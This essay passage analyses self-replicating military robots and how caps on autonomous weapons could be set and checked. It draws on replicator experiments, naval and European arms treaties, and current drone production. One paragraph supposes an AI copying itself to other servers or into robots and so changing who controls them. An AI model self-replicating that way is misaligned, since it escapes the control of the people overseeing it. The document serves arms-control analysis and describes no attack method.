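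Gubrud limited his argument to cases where no nuclear "balance of terror" holds the two sides back. A government that expects nuclear retaliation has little reason to strike first just because it has twice as many robots. He thought, however, that automated production might eventually weaken nuclear deterrence by making shelters and missile interceptors cheap. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* makes a related argument about cost. If an extra missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles more cheaply than the defender can stop them. A state that automated most of the labor of military production could reverse that ratio while its enemy's costs stayed the same. It would then have less to fear from the missiles that survived its first strike.

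### How fast could robots build robots?

Gubrud assumed molecular machines that copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes, with a complete build-up in about a day. He expected early versions to be slower and to need special facilities. The first-strike argument depends on this speed. A government that waits a week has lost if doubling takes minutes, but the wait hardly matters if doubling takes a year, as the table shows. The last column is based on the first model, with losses of 5 percent a day and no factory deliveries.

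| Doubling time | Growth per day | Shortfall of a side that starts a week late | Share of losses it must repair to avoid shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 10% | 50% | None |
| 30 days | 2.3% | 15% | 53% |
| 6 months | 0.4% | 3% | 92% |
| 1 year | 0.2% | 1% | 96% |

Recent estimates mostly fall toward the bottom of the table. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. It uses 2017 US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, and a method of von Neumann's for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. Output would double about once a year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. If people consume half the output, doubling takes 20 months.

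For these figures, Binder assumes that artificial intelligence can already do all human cognitive work, though he says current systems are not close to that. The figures also describe an economy that has already been through the transition. Starting from today's factories, he expects total production to take several years to double. But he assumes that there is no new technology and that production methods are still designed around human workers, so growth could eventually be faster.

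In his calculation, a whole industrial economy copies itself, including its mines, power stations and chip plants. No group of robots at a forward depot comes close to producing as large a share of what it would need to copy itself.

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, studied factories run by people and mostly set aside robots building robots. Annual output of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months, but from such a small base that they consider the trend unreliable. Output of four-legged robots has been doubling every ten months. A huge surge in demand might shorten that to between five and eight months, judging by past episodes such as mobilization in the Second World War. They expect robots that help build robots to speed up growth further after the first few waves of production.

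In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for a much shorter doubling time of one week, which is still several hundred times as long as Gubrud's fifteen minutes. They describe a progression from human labor directed by AI, through autonomous replicators, to manufacturing with atomic precision. That final stage would be close to the technology Gubrud had in mind, and the first-strike argument would regain much of its force.

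With yearly doubling, copying would do little to replace losses in heavy combat, since the robots would have to repair 96 percent of their losses just to keep their numbers steady. Yearly doubling could still have a very large effect on a long rivalry. Binder points out that a two-year head start means four times the production. If that became four times as many weapons, the square law would make it sixteen times the fighting strength. A government that expected this might consider attacking before the gap opened. But unlike a government facing replicators that double in minutes, it would have months or years to decide, expand its own production or negotiate.

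### Materials, chips, transport and bombs

Exponential growth must also eventually stop. Gubrud expected the race to slow only when each side began to run out of matter and energy. Binder does not think minerals would stop an automated economy early, because mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would push the doubling time closer to two years. During the transition, the first doubling of electricity generation would take about four years.

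Factories and components would slow the early stages more. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. A system that has to build such factories to copy itself cannot double every 30 days. Humanoid robots also need precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Existing world output of reducers would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of it were used for humanoids. Drones are less constrained because workshops can assemble them without purpose-built factories.

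A single scarce part can end a robot force's exponential growth and limit it to a fixed daily output, like that of an ordinary factory. The force described earlier copies itself at 3 percent a day and repairs three quarters of its losses. If every copy needs an imported processor and 40 processors arrive each day, copying hits that limit when the force reaches about 1,330 robots. After that, the robots can add only 40 a day, and the force levels off at 3,200. Controls on processors could therefore limit reproduction even where nobody could inspect the robots, as long as the owner had no large stockpile.

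The robots also have to reach the battlefield. Turchin calculates that a billion drones of 100 grams each would weigh 100,000 tons, which only large cargo ships could deliver. Small battery-powered drones fly for about ten minutes and cover one or two kilometers, so a carrier has to bring them close to their targets. Robots that are built near the front don't have to be shipped there, but this greatly reduces shipping only if they can make most of their parts from local material, because the other parts still have to be brought in.

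An enemy can also attack the sites where machines are copied. Destroying half the copying machines sets growth back by one doubling time, which is a month for the 30-day replicators and a year for an economy like Binder's. Fast replicators recover so quickly that an attacker has to strike repeatedly. A single successful raid on slow replicators causes a longer delay, which gives an enemy a reason to strike early even when nobody is rushing to build. Spreading the machines over many sites would make such a raid harder, but each site would then need its own supply of power and parts.

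## How far can machines copy, build or repair themselves today?

Nobody has yet demonstrated a robot that builds a working copy of itself from raw material. Researchers have demonstrated robots that assemble copies of themselves from finished parts, usually on a purpose-built floor or track. In those experiments, people supplied the parts, power and program, and often steered the robots. These robots are much more like the ones that unpack crates at the forward depot in the example than the self-sufficient machines that Drexler and Gubrud feared.

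### Copies from finished parts

The geneticist Lionel Penrose made a very simple replicator in the 1950s out of shaped wooden blocks. When he shook a tray of loose blocks, they stayed loose, but if he first added a pair already hooked together, the shaking pushed other blocks into the same arrangement for as long as loose blocks remained. Later researchers repeated the idea with magnets, electrical units and programmable robot modules, according to *More Recent Developments*, a chapter in a history of self-replicating machines written around 2020.

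In 1967, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse proposed comparing self-replicating machines by everything they need from their surroundings, including energy, information, tools and prefabricated parts. He called this the *Rahmen*, or frame. A replicator that needs a more complicated frame is less autonomous. Zuse expected practical machines to use a few standard parts and have an external control system. He began building an automatic assembly machine based on these ideas but abandoned it in 1974, apparently before it worked.

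In 2005 a Cornell University group that included the engineer Hod Lipson built robots out of cubes about 10 centimeters across, each with its own motor, processor, and electromagnets to grip its neighbors. A tower of four cubes bent down, picked up new cubes from fixed feeding points and stacked them into a second tower. This took about two and a half minutes, compared with the fifteen minutes Gubrud allowed his molecular machines. But a doubling time means little unless it includes the time needed to make the supplied parts, and this one does not. The robot was quick because the cubes arrived with all the difficult parts already inside, and it could build nothing once people stopped putting out cubes.

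Gregory Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins University worked toward simpler parts. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes several remote-controlled prototypes from a 2002 student course there. Chirikjian and his student Jackrit Suthakorn defined self-replication as "the process of assembling a functional robot from passive components", provided the result is an exact copy. By this definition the depot robots replicate, even though they make none of their parts.

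Lee and Chirikjian (2007), in *Robotic self-replication*, built a robot that assembled six supplied subsystems into a working replica in a partly structured setting. Simpler parts leave more of the work to the assembling robot, so this result is better evidence of self-replication than stacking cubes that are already nearly robots. The demonstration still covered only a single step, from one robot to its replica. *More Recent Developments* concludes that such machines need so much time and such specialized surroundings that physical replicators are a long way from evolving to any significant degree. The prospect of copying errors gradually turning one weapon into another is therefore remote.

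### Making the parts

NASA's 1980 design for a lunar factory went much further, but NASA did not pursue it. Robots would have cast most of the factory's parts from molten rock and purified metal. To grow, the factory would have needed chlorine to extract aluminum, and chlorine is very rare on the Moon.

Three-dimensional printers have brought partial self-copying into ordinary workshops. The RepRap, a printer with a freely available design, makes many of its own plastic parts, but people buy its motors and electronics and assemble it. *More Recent Developments* reports that, in general, printers could not yet make a whole robot unaided, because the electronics, power source and actuators (the parts that produce movement) all need different materials. The engineer Alex Ellery, who studies replicators made only from lunar materials, considers printing motors a key hurdle. He sees many problems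 but no fundamental barrier.

A cyclic fabrication system is a set of materials, tools and processes that can produce all or most of its own components. In *Towards cyclic fabrication systems* (2009), Moses, Yamaguchi and Chirikjian described three separate proofs of principle that they had built: some basic manufacturing tools, a manipulator designed to assemble the same type of modules it was made from, and a simple electric motor made largely from raw materials. Combining these into one machine that copies itself is a much larger task, because every tool has to be good enough to make the next one.

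Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of different parts. In 2017, Will Langford and colleagues proposed building replicators from just thirteen types of part, which would simplify assembly, but someone would still have to make the parts. Philip Metzger and colleagues would begin on the Moon with machines that are steered from Earth and make only some of their own parts, then gradually increase that share. Their modeling suggested that such an industry would need 20 to 40 years to become self-sufficient. That estimate comes from advocates of the idea, and it describes the growth of an industry, which no army could start after a war had broken out.

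### Robots that grow from other robots

Lipson later moved to Columbia University, where his group began studying growth and repair in robots. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes a module called a Truss Link, a bar 28 centimeters long that can stretch to 43 centimeters and has a magnetic connector at each end. The magnets turn freely, so links can join over a wide range of angles without precise alignment. A single link can only crawl forward and backward.

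The group uses "robot metabolism" to mean that a robot grows by taking in parts and sheds those it no longer needs. Only robots made of the same components may physically help it, which rules out an outside crane or assembly arm. People may supply energy and material, but the material has to come as robots or robot parts. Because these can be finished modules, a robot can meet the definition without being able to make any parts.

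The main experiment used seven links on a track 3.9 meters long, with slopes, a ledge and an obstacle. It went as follows.

1. Three loose links joined to form a triangle, and three others formed a three-pointed star.
2. The triangle and the star joined into a flat diamond with a tail.
3. The diamond crawled off the ledge and, leaning on the obstacle, folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces.
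4. The tetrahedron picked up the seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two thirds faster down a slope.

A person at a keyboard controlled the links throughout, either directly or by starting programmed movements. Folding the diamond was the hardest step: over 37 attempts, the team kept adjusting the track while the operator learned the controls, and they first formed a tetrahedron on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment.

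The team also ran 2,000 simulations, each lasting 20 simulated minutes, in which the links moved at random. The diamond appeared in 44.3 percent of them, helped by starting positions that matched those of the physical experiment. The tetrahedron never appeared. Wyder and colleagues argue that it would have appeared with more runs and more time, and that links could therefore grow even if they acted randomly. The operator's success proves that the shape is possible, but it doesn't show how long random movement would take to produce it.

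The repair experiments are closer to what an army would want. The operator drove robots off a 30-centimeter ledge so that the impact pulled their links apart. Robots in the shape of a triangle, a star and a diamond each regained their shape at least once, but several other attempts failed, some because links rolled away down the ramp. The team kept the drop low to avoid damaging the links, so the robots were only reconnecting undamaged ones.

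In another test, a tetrahedron replaced a "dead" link. It attached itself to a spare, let the dead link fall away, toppled over twice to get into position, and lifted the spare into place. The sequence took about six minutes and needed a slope. The robot did not mend the dead link, so it could not have repaired itself once the spares ran out.

In the experiment that came closest to reproduction, one robot helped to raise another. A tetrahedron with a walking stick stood on a platform, reached down through a slot and lifted a flat group of six links until they could close into a new tetrahedron. The team tried various arrangements over 61 trials. The final arrangement produced three tetrahedrons in ten attempts. Operator errors, weak batteries and lost wireless connections caused many of the failures. The new robots were not exact copies, because they had six links and their helper had seven,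 and none of them raised another robot. In principle, a new tetrahedron could pick up a seventh link, as in the main experiment, and then help the next group.

Even if that worked every time, the number of robots would grow only as fast as people delivered links. Taking parts from other robots would let a force replace more of its losses, but it still could not multiply without new modules from outside. Suppose the 400 robots knocked out in the example had 20 modules each, and half of the modules still worked. The survivors could rebuild 200 robots from those 4,000 modules, and then the supply would be gone.

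The links cost more than $200 each in materials, so a seven-link robot that can do little more than crawl costs over $1,400. They have no cameras or other sensors for finding parts by themselves. Wyder and colleagues call applications of robot metabolism "distant but inevitable". Their results support "distant", but they base "inevitable" on the argument that human engineers will be unable to maintain ever larger numbers of robots. That is a reason to want the technology, but it does not show that the technology will work.

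### Robots in robot factories

Industrial robots already help to make industrial robots. The Japanese company Fanuc, for example, has long used its own robot arms to build more of them. Such factories produce complete commercial machines, so they matter far more to military production than any laboratory replicator does.

These production lines also differ from a robot that copies itself. Engineers laid out the stations where the arms work, trucks deliver the parts, and managers decide what the line will make. Such a line counts as production, and it would also fail the Columbia group's test for robot metabolism because the growing machine depends on outside equipment.

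Manufacturers may advertise that such a line runs for days without staff, but that figure measures saved labor, not closure. A line could run unattended for a month on purchased motors and circuit boards and have almost no closure. To judge how close a factory is to copying itself, an outsider would need to know what share of its own parts it makes, who fixes the line when it stops, and who builds the next factory. A video of one humanoid robot tightening bolts on another is also weak evidence unless the company reports how often the robot failed and whether a person was steering it. The Columbia group reported both details, without which its videos would make its results look much more impressive than they were.

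Such lines could still weaken a limit on production because, as Gubrud warned, a state could expand its output without waiting for labor. But it would need just as many parts.

### The Navy's "breeding" robots

Fabbaloo's *Wanted* (2011) reported that in March 2011 the US Navy invited proposals, under a program for small companies, for "a swarm of micro-robotic fabrication machines" to make new materials and components. Each robot would repeat one simple task, such as picking up a piece, dispensing a liquid or joining two components. Together they would assemble products from building blocks measured in millionths or billionths of a meter.

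Popular Science's *The Navy Wants a Swarm of Semi-Autonomous Breeding Robots* concluded that the Navy wanted robots that could make more robots. Ackerman, in *No, the Navy Is Not Trying to Start the Robot Apocalypse*, dismissed the talk of an uprising but also thought the products might include other robots. The passages both articles quote from the request do not mention robots as a product, or copying of any kind. The idea was the journalists' own inference, though not an absurd one, since a swarm that can make many kinds of component could perhaps make some for robots.

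In Popular Science's account, the more practical use is for a damaged ship to make its own spare parts at sea instead of waiting on a long supply line. That would be field repair, but a workshop that can make any spare part for a robot can eventually make a full set of parts.

The request had three phases, and the first required only a proof of concept. It is unclear whether the Navy awarded any contract under it, and no working swarm is known to have resulted. The US Navy's *Micro-factory for Miniaturization, Portability and Remote Production* (2006) describes an earlier proposal from Microlution, a Chicago company, for a small, portable factory rather than a swarm. The proposal built on an automated prototype from the University of Illinois that had been part of a US Army grant.

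DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has paid for work that looks more like the 2011 request. The aim was to demonstrate a factory that used more than 1,000 micro-robots. The University of Florida's *Levitated Microfactories for High-speed Adaptive Microassembly* describes the university's share of the work, which it did as a subcontractor to SRI International, the research institute that was to make the robots. Each robot has a magnetic base, 3 millimeters square in the starting design, with a tool on top.

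In Scientific American's *Tiny Toilers*, the SRI researcher Ron Pelrine explains that the power, the sensors and most of the machinery for movement are outside the small magnetic robots. Circuits under the work surface move the magnets. The robots can build things but cannot leave the surface. A separate manufacturing process makes them, so they are better understood as moving parts of one machine than as a population that could reproduce.

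### Programs that copy themselves

Software has copied itself from computer to computer for decades. A worm written by Robert Morris spread across the internet in November 1988 and caused widespread damage. In the early 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray created Tierra, a system in which short programs copied themselves with small errors and competed for space in a computer's memory. *More Recent Developments* recounts that some evolved into parasites that used their neighbors' code to reproduce. Programs can multiply this way because the computers already exist, and each copy needs only some memory and processing time. An artificial intelligence that copied itself to another server would likewise gain a second host without building anything. Copying itself into all 1,000 robots in the example would not add a robot, but it might change who controlled them, which could be very dangerous.

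Some proposed rules do not distinguish between copying a program and copying a machine. The Asilomar AI Principles, which more than 3,800 researchers and other supporters had signed by about 2020, call for strict controls on AI systems that self-replicate in a way that could rapidly increase their "quality or quantity". A treaty on robots would have to specify which kind of copying it meant, because inspectors would look for program copies and machine copies in different places.

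### What still comes from outside

Among robot parts, laboratories have made the most visible progress on motors. Moses and colleagues made one, showing that a small workshop can produce a simple motor from basic materials. But a military ground robot needs strong, efficient, nearly identical motors and precise gears. Even the Columbia group bought its actuators, and says that the ones on the market limited how light and strong its links could be.

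Machines are much further from making their own chips. None of the robots described here made its own processor, and NASA's designers were willing to ship microchips to the Moon. In the late 1990s a project called Embryonics developed circuits meant to repair and replicate themselves, but such a circuit copies its layout into spare areas of a factory-made chip, much as a program spreads through memory. Making the chip itself takes specialized plants, very pure materials and many suppliers, so it could not be done in a forward depot.

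Batteries have to be made and charged. The Truss Links carry their own batteries but have no charging circuit, and the team suggests adding one. Charging is the easier problem because a field robot could plug itself into a generator or a solar panel, while making new battery cells requires refined chemicals and carefully controlled production.

Copies of an armed robot would also need explosives and ammunition, but this research hardly covers them because it focused on biology, manufacturing or space. Making explosives is chemical work that has little in common with bolting modules together, so progress in robot assembly does little to help machines make them.

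People also do work that a list of parts leaves out. They design the track, notice that a shaft has come loose, decide that an attempt has failed and start again. Freitas and Merkle wanted replicators to keep depending on people. People could withhold a replicator's instructions, as in their broadcast architecture, and could also control its raw materials. *More Recent Developments* reports that they also wanted a legal ban on replicators that are not inherently safe. Engineers do not have to design in this dependence today, because every working replicator stops when people stop supplying it. Requiring it would restrict only a state whose robots could make most of these parts themselves.

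## Could the number of autonomous weapons be capped before a war?

A cap agreed now would limit ordinary production, because no army has robots that copy themselves quickly enough to exceed the cap. States have capped battleships, tanks and combat aircraft, and some of those caps held for more than a decade. Robots are harder to count, mainly because many are small, cheap and almost identical to civilian machines.

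Suppose two rivals agree to hold no more than 1,000 armed ground robots each. Their treaty has to define an armed ground robot and include a counting rule that determines when a machine enters and leaves the total. A robot might count once it leaves the factory or only once it joins a unit, and a wreck might count until someone cuts it up. Each state has to declare a baseline, the number it holds on an agreed date, and inspectors need enough access to check that number and any later changes. The parties must also know how they may respond to breakout, when one state builds beyond the cap. They might, for example, suspend the treaty or build up to match.

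Arms treaties often use counting rules that are less accurate but easier to check. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many. A robot treaty could likewise count every machine of a declared type as armed and autonomous, whatever equipment and software it has when inspected.

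### Airframes, launchers, control stations or licences

A cap would most obviously count drone airframes and ground robot hulls, which inspectors can tag, weigh and identify by serial number. An owner can evade the count by keeping robots in pieces. If 500 workers each take two hours to assemble a drone from a kit and work ten hours a day, they finish 2,500 drones a day. A state with a cap of 10,000 could double its force in four days without making any new parts, so the treaty would have to count kits too, or at least some part that every drone needs. An owner can also evade the count by keeping the robots whole but storing their guns in another building.

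Nuclear treaties often counted launchers, because missile silos and submarines are hard to hide. Counting launchers could also work for loitering munitions that soldiers fire from tubes on a truck. Fifty trucks with 20 tubes each can launch 1,000 munitions at once, and 10,000 more with ten reloads. A cap on launchers therefore limits the size of a salvo better than the size of the stock. This is still useful, because the size of the opening salvo decides whether a first strike can overwhelm the defenses. The cap would not limit small quadcopters, which take off from the ground.

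A cap on control stations would restrict remotely piloted aircraft, which can fly only as many missions at once as there are stations and crews. For autonomous weapons, it would do harm by rewarding states for putting more robots under each station and leaving more decisions to software. The station for a small drone may also be just a tablet computer.

A cap on software licences could restrain a state whose foreign supplier controls the licence keys, but not the supplier itself. Licensing seems the most direct approach because the software makes the weapon autonomous. A treaty could allow each state 1,000 licensed copies of a targeting program, each tied to one machine's processor. But a program costs nothing to copy, and a state that writes its own needs no licence.

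Hulls and airframes are the best of these units for robots that return from a mission, and launchers may suit some munitions. All three can be counted without finding out whether the machines are autonomous.

### Altmann's ceilings

In 2013, Altmann worked out numerical limits as a fallback to the general ban he still preferred. Both the ban and the limits would cover armed uncrewed vehicles, whether a human or a machine selects the targets.

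As in 2005, he turned to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. Its negotiators had deliberately defined tanks and aircraft without mentioning a crew, so an uncrewed tank counts as a tank. But the definitions work badly for small machines. A battle tank must weigh at least 16.5 metric tons and carry a gun of at least 75 millimeters, and the lightest category with a heavy gun starts at 6 tons. The example's car-sized robots with machine guns are too light and too lightly armed for either category, so the treaty would let a state have 100,000 of them. The definition of combat aircraft has the opposite problem because it sets no minimum size. Read literally, it would make a state already at its aircraft limit give up a fighter jet for every small armed drone it added.

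Altmann expected states to refuse that exchange and to demand separate limits for small drones in the thousands or tens of thousands. He proposed classing armed uncrewed vehicles by empty weight, with thresholds of 100 and 1,000 kilograms for fixed-wing aircraft and ground vehicles and 50 and 500 kilograms for helicopters. He wanted ceilings for the light aircraft classes to be no more than a few times those for full-sized aircraft, because large numbers make surprise attacks easier. Where possible, crewed and uncrewed vehicles would share a ceiling, so that a state at the ceiling could add robots only by giving up other vehicles. States would also declare their unarmed military vehicles.

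Inspectors would visit bases, test sites and training grounds with cameras, tape measures and portable scales. They would look for gun mounts, bomb bays and attachment points under the wings. These are ordinary arms-control methods, and they would probably work for a vehicle of several tons. Altmann thought the prospects for acceptance were mixed.

### Why numbers matter more when weapons are autonomous

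The supply of trained people limits how many remotely piloted drones a state can use at once. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013, argues that autonomy removes this limit. He calls this scalability, meaning that twice as many machines can kill twice as many people without needing twice as many people to run them. In his speculative scenario, a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish carries three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. A shipping container could hold a million of them, and a few people could launch them all together. He adds that such attacks, unlike nuclear ones, could grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious threshold.

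The argument holds for controlling the weapons, but other work still grows with their number. Somebody has to charge a million batteries, load a million explosives and bring the container within a few kilometers of the victims. A large army might manage this more easily than the small group people usually imagine. But an army that needs one pilot per drone can send out 10,000 drones at once only if it has 10,000 pilots on duty, and its rivals can watch it train them. If the drones are autonomous, rivals lose that warning and have to watch the stock of drones instead.

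Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, compares swarms with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which he distinguishes from conventional weapons by how much harm they do, their moral character, and the unusual way they injure people, such as by disease or radiation. A swarm that moves and chooses targets by itself meets the harm criterion, since 10,000 drones with large bombs or missiles would meet almost any threshold for mass casualties. It also meets the moral criterion for now, because it cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers, but it does not injure people in an unusual way, because its bombs and bullets are ordinary. Kallenborn concludes that armed, fully autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction, though he expects them to be a poor strategic deterrent because so many defenses could work against them.

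Harm is the weaker part of this case, because 10,000 artillery pieces would also meet that standard. The swarm differs in combining large numbers with a poor ability to tell civilians from soldiers, though its software may improve. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Kallenborn says that if one drone mistakes a civilian for a soldier and shares the mistake, 10,000 drones may act on it. Errors in a connected swarm can therefore do more harm than the same errors in separate machines.

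It is less clear that any of this supports a cap. States have banned biological and chemical weapons outright, and if swarms belong in the same category, a legal allowance of 10,000 drones would be odd. A cap on total holdings would not limit the size of a swarm either. An owner can turn ten groups of 100 robots into one swarm of 1,000 by letting them exchange data, and inspectors cannot see that change from outside.

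*Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons*, a later Brookings commentary by Kallenborn, proposes a more flexible model based on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sorts chemicals into three schedules with different restrictions. He would sort autonomous weapons by how likely they are to make a mistake and how badly civilians would suffer from it. Ship defenses against missiles would be in the lowest tier, and weapons that use machine learning to attack people would be higher. Autonomous nuclear, chemical or biological weapons would be in the top tier, and no one should ever use them. A treaty could cap some tiers and ban others, although two weapons with the same body but different software might belong in different tiers.

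In 2019, Russell joined a small meeting of supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons at the home of the physicist Max Tegmark, where they discussed banning only weapons below a minimum weight and explosive payload. The precedent was the St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. In the podcast, Russell mentions a payload of 5 or 20 kilograms as a possible threshold. Such a rule would ban the weapons that are hardest to count and easiest to smuggle, but let the major powers keep their autonomous tanks, submarines and aircraft.

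Russell sees serious drawbacks to the rule. States would in effect accept that machines may decide whom to kill, manufacturers would keep pressing for smaller weapons, and a black market would probably develop. The rule would also not limit the number of larger robots. It would work best combined with a cap, so that states banned armed machines too small to count and limited the number of the rest. Altmann proposed something close to this.

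### Battleships, 1922 to 1936

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), written by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth for CNAS, a Washington research institute, reviews attempts at arms control since antiquity. It finds that success depends on whether states want a limit and whether the limit is feasible. States want one when a weapon seems horrible or destabilizing and is not too useful. A limit is feasible when the rule is clear, states can comply with it and see whether others do, and only a few states need to agree. Complicated rules can still work, especially in peacetime and between few parties.

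The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had most of these advantages. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy wanted to avoid an expensive race in capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), named every capital ship that each power could keep. The United States could keep 18, Britain 22 and the others 10 each. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all their other capital ships, including those still under construction. In the long run, replacement ships could total no more than 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

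The drafters knew that a navy can grow stronger without adding ships. They therefore limited numbers, replacement and reconstruction together:

- A new capital ship could displace at most 35,000 tons and carry guns of at most 16 inches. In general, as Naval Gazing (2018) summarizes the rules, powers could begin replacing their ships only after a ten-year pause in building, and only once a ship was 20 years old. They could replace a lost ship at once, within their tonnage.
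- Powers could rebuild the ships they kept only to protect them against aircraft and submarines, and could add no more than 3,000 tons to each. With a few exceptions, they could not fit larger guns or thicker side armor.
- A ship due for scrapping had to lose its guns, ammunition, range-finders and radio within six months, so that no one could quickly return it to service.
- In peacetime, nobody could prepare merchant ships for conversion into warships, apart from stiffening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches.

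The treaty also stopped the United States, Britain and Japan from expanding their naval repair and maintenance facilities in many of their Pacific possessions. This is a rare example of a limit on repair capacity, though it applied to fixed bases and states accepted it in peacetime.

Japan agreed to a smaller fleet partly because the United States was so much richer. According to *Washington Naval Treaty*, Japan's economy was then 18 percent the size of the American one, but it had 55 percent as many capital ships. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that a treaty would also shrink the American fleet. A cap can therefore appeal to a weaker producer that expects to lose an unrestricted race. The stronger producer needs a different reason to agree, such as saving money.

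The treaty ended the race in battleships for more than a decade without any inspections. CNAS suggests the powers may have assumed they could see such large ships being built. The powers competed instead in ships the treaty did not fully limit. It limited a cruiser's size and guns but not the number of cruisers, so navies built many at the 10,000-ton maximum. Aircraft carriers below 10,000 tons did not count toward the carrier limits.

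In 1930 the naval powers agreed in London to lay down no replacement capital ships until the end of 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Japan renounced the naval treaties on 29 December 1934, according to Wright (2021), and the limits lapsed two years later. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute cites the historian Stephen Pelz, who saw the failure of the next London conference as the start of a naval race that culminated at Pearl Harbor. Even if the treaty had survived, it would have allowed a power at war to suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended.

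The rules on replacing and rebuilding battleships would be the hardest to copy for robots. A replacement age of 20 years would be useless for a drone that explodes on its first mission. The counterpart of rebuilding a battleship is often a software update, which takes minutes and involves no construction work that foreign observers could see.

### Tanks and aircraft, 1990 to 2023

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, was much more intrusive. It limited NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact each to 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armored combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each state had its own share. States exchanged detailed lists of what they held and where, and inspectors from the other side could visit at short notice to check them.

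By the mid-1990s the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons, and inspectors had begun visits that eventually numbered in the thousands. Few arms-control agreements have removed as much equipment. The treaty also shows how a counting rule encourages evasion. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the ceilings did not apply. It then claimed that three army divisions were exempt because they belonged to the navy's coastal forces. The other parties objected, and the Soviet Union dropped the claim in 1991.

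Altmann notes that the United States and Britain never declared their armed Predator and Reaper drones under the treaty because they had stationed them in the Middle East, outside the area it covered. The parties last updated their shared list of weapon types in 1997, long before most armies had armed robots.

Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2007 in a dispute with NATO over an updated version of it and over Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova. It formally withdrew in November 2023, during its full-scale war against Ukraine, and the NATO members then suspended the treaty. Inspection worked as long as the parties wanted it, but it could not hold a major power to a ceiling it no longer accepted.

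### What the factories make now

These ceilings look small beside current drone production. Ukraine's defense ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025, which pilots usually fly into their targets while watching the drone's camera feed through goggles. President Vladimir Putin said that Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million drones of various types in 2024. These numbers are a purchasing target and a wartime leader's claim, not inspected counts. China does not publish comparable numbers for its armed forces, but Chinese companies dominate the market for small civilian drones and supply parts to both Russia and Ukraine.

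The United States offers a clearer case of production falling short of a target. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. Despite its name, the program did not involve self-replicating machines. When the deadline came, the press reported that only hundreds of systems had been delivered, and the Pentagon moved the work to a new organization, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. A later program, Drone Dominance, called for a first round of 30,000 small attack drones, planned for delivery in mid-2026, and far larger orders after that.

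Most of the drones in the Ukrainian and Russian totals are remotely operated. Some can track a target on their own over the last few hundred meters, usually after a pilot has selected it. A cap limited to autonomous weapons would exclude nearly all of these drones, even though many could become autonomous with better software and perhaps a better processor.

If Putin's number is right, Russian forces received about 4,100 drones a day, so a cap of 10,000 would equal less than three days' deliveries. Ground robots are scarcer. Ukraine planned to supply about 15,000 in 2025, many of them to carry cargo or evacuate the wounded. At that rate, 1,000 robots equal more than three weeks' deliveries. A cap on ground vehicles would give other states more time to react than a cap on small drones, although a state can arm a cargo robot by adding a gun.

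### Checking a cap in peacetime

The time a rival needs to notice and respond matters more than the exact cap. Suppose the cap is 1,000 armed robots, a factory can make 100 a day, inspectors come every 30 days, and the other side needs another 60 days to increase its own production. A state that starts cheating just after an inspection can add 9,000 robots before its rival can respond, nine times the cap. More frequent inspections would shorten the 30-day delay. Limiting the number of assembly lines would reduce daily output, which is the purpose of Gubrud's proposed pledge not to prepare for mass production.

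Factory monitoring works well for large products that can leave only through a few gates. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk and checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Small drones are harder to monitor because they come from many workshops, including rented rooms, and the parts fit in a van. A civilian factory that makes camera drones can also switch to military ones with little visible change. The naval treaty could forbid gun mounts on merchant ships, but a camera drone may need no military preparation until somebody attaches a grenade.

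CNAS points out that even if a state let inspectors read its weapons' code, it could install another version across a whole fleet after they left. The study considers using devices that watch continuously for changes, and permanently fixing the permitted code into the hardware. Both need further technical work. With continuous monitoring, an ordinary update on the eve of a conflict could also trigger an alarm and make other states believe that the owner was breaking out of the limits.

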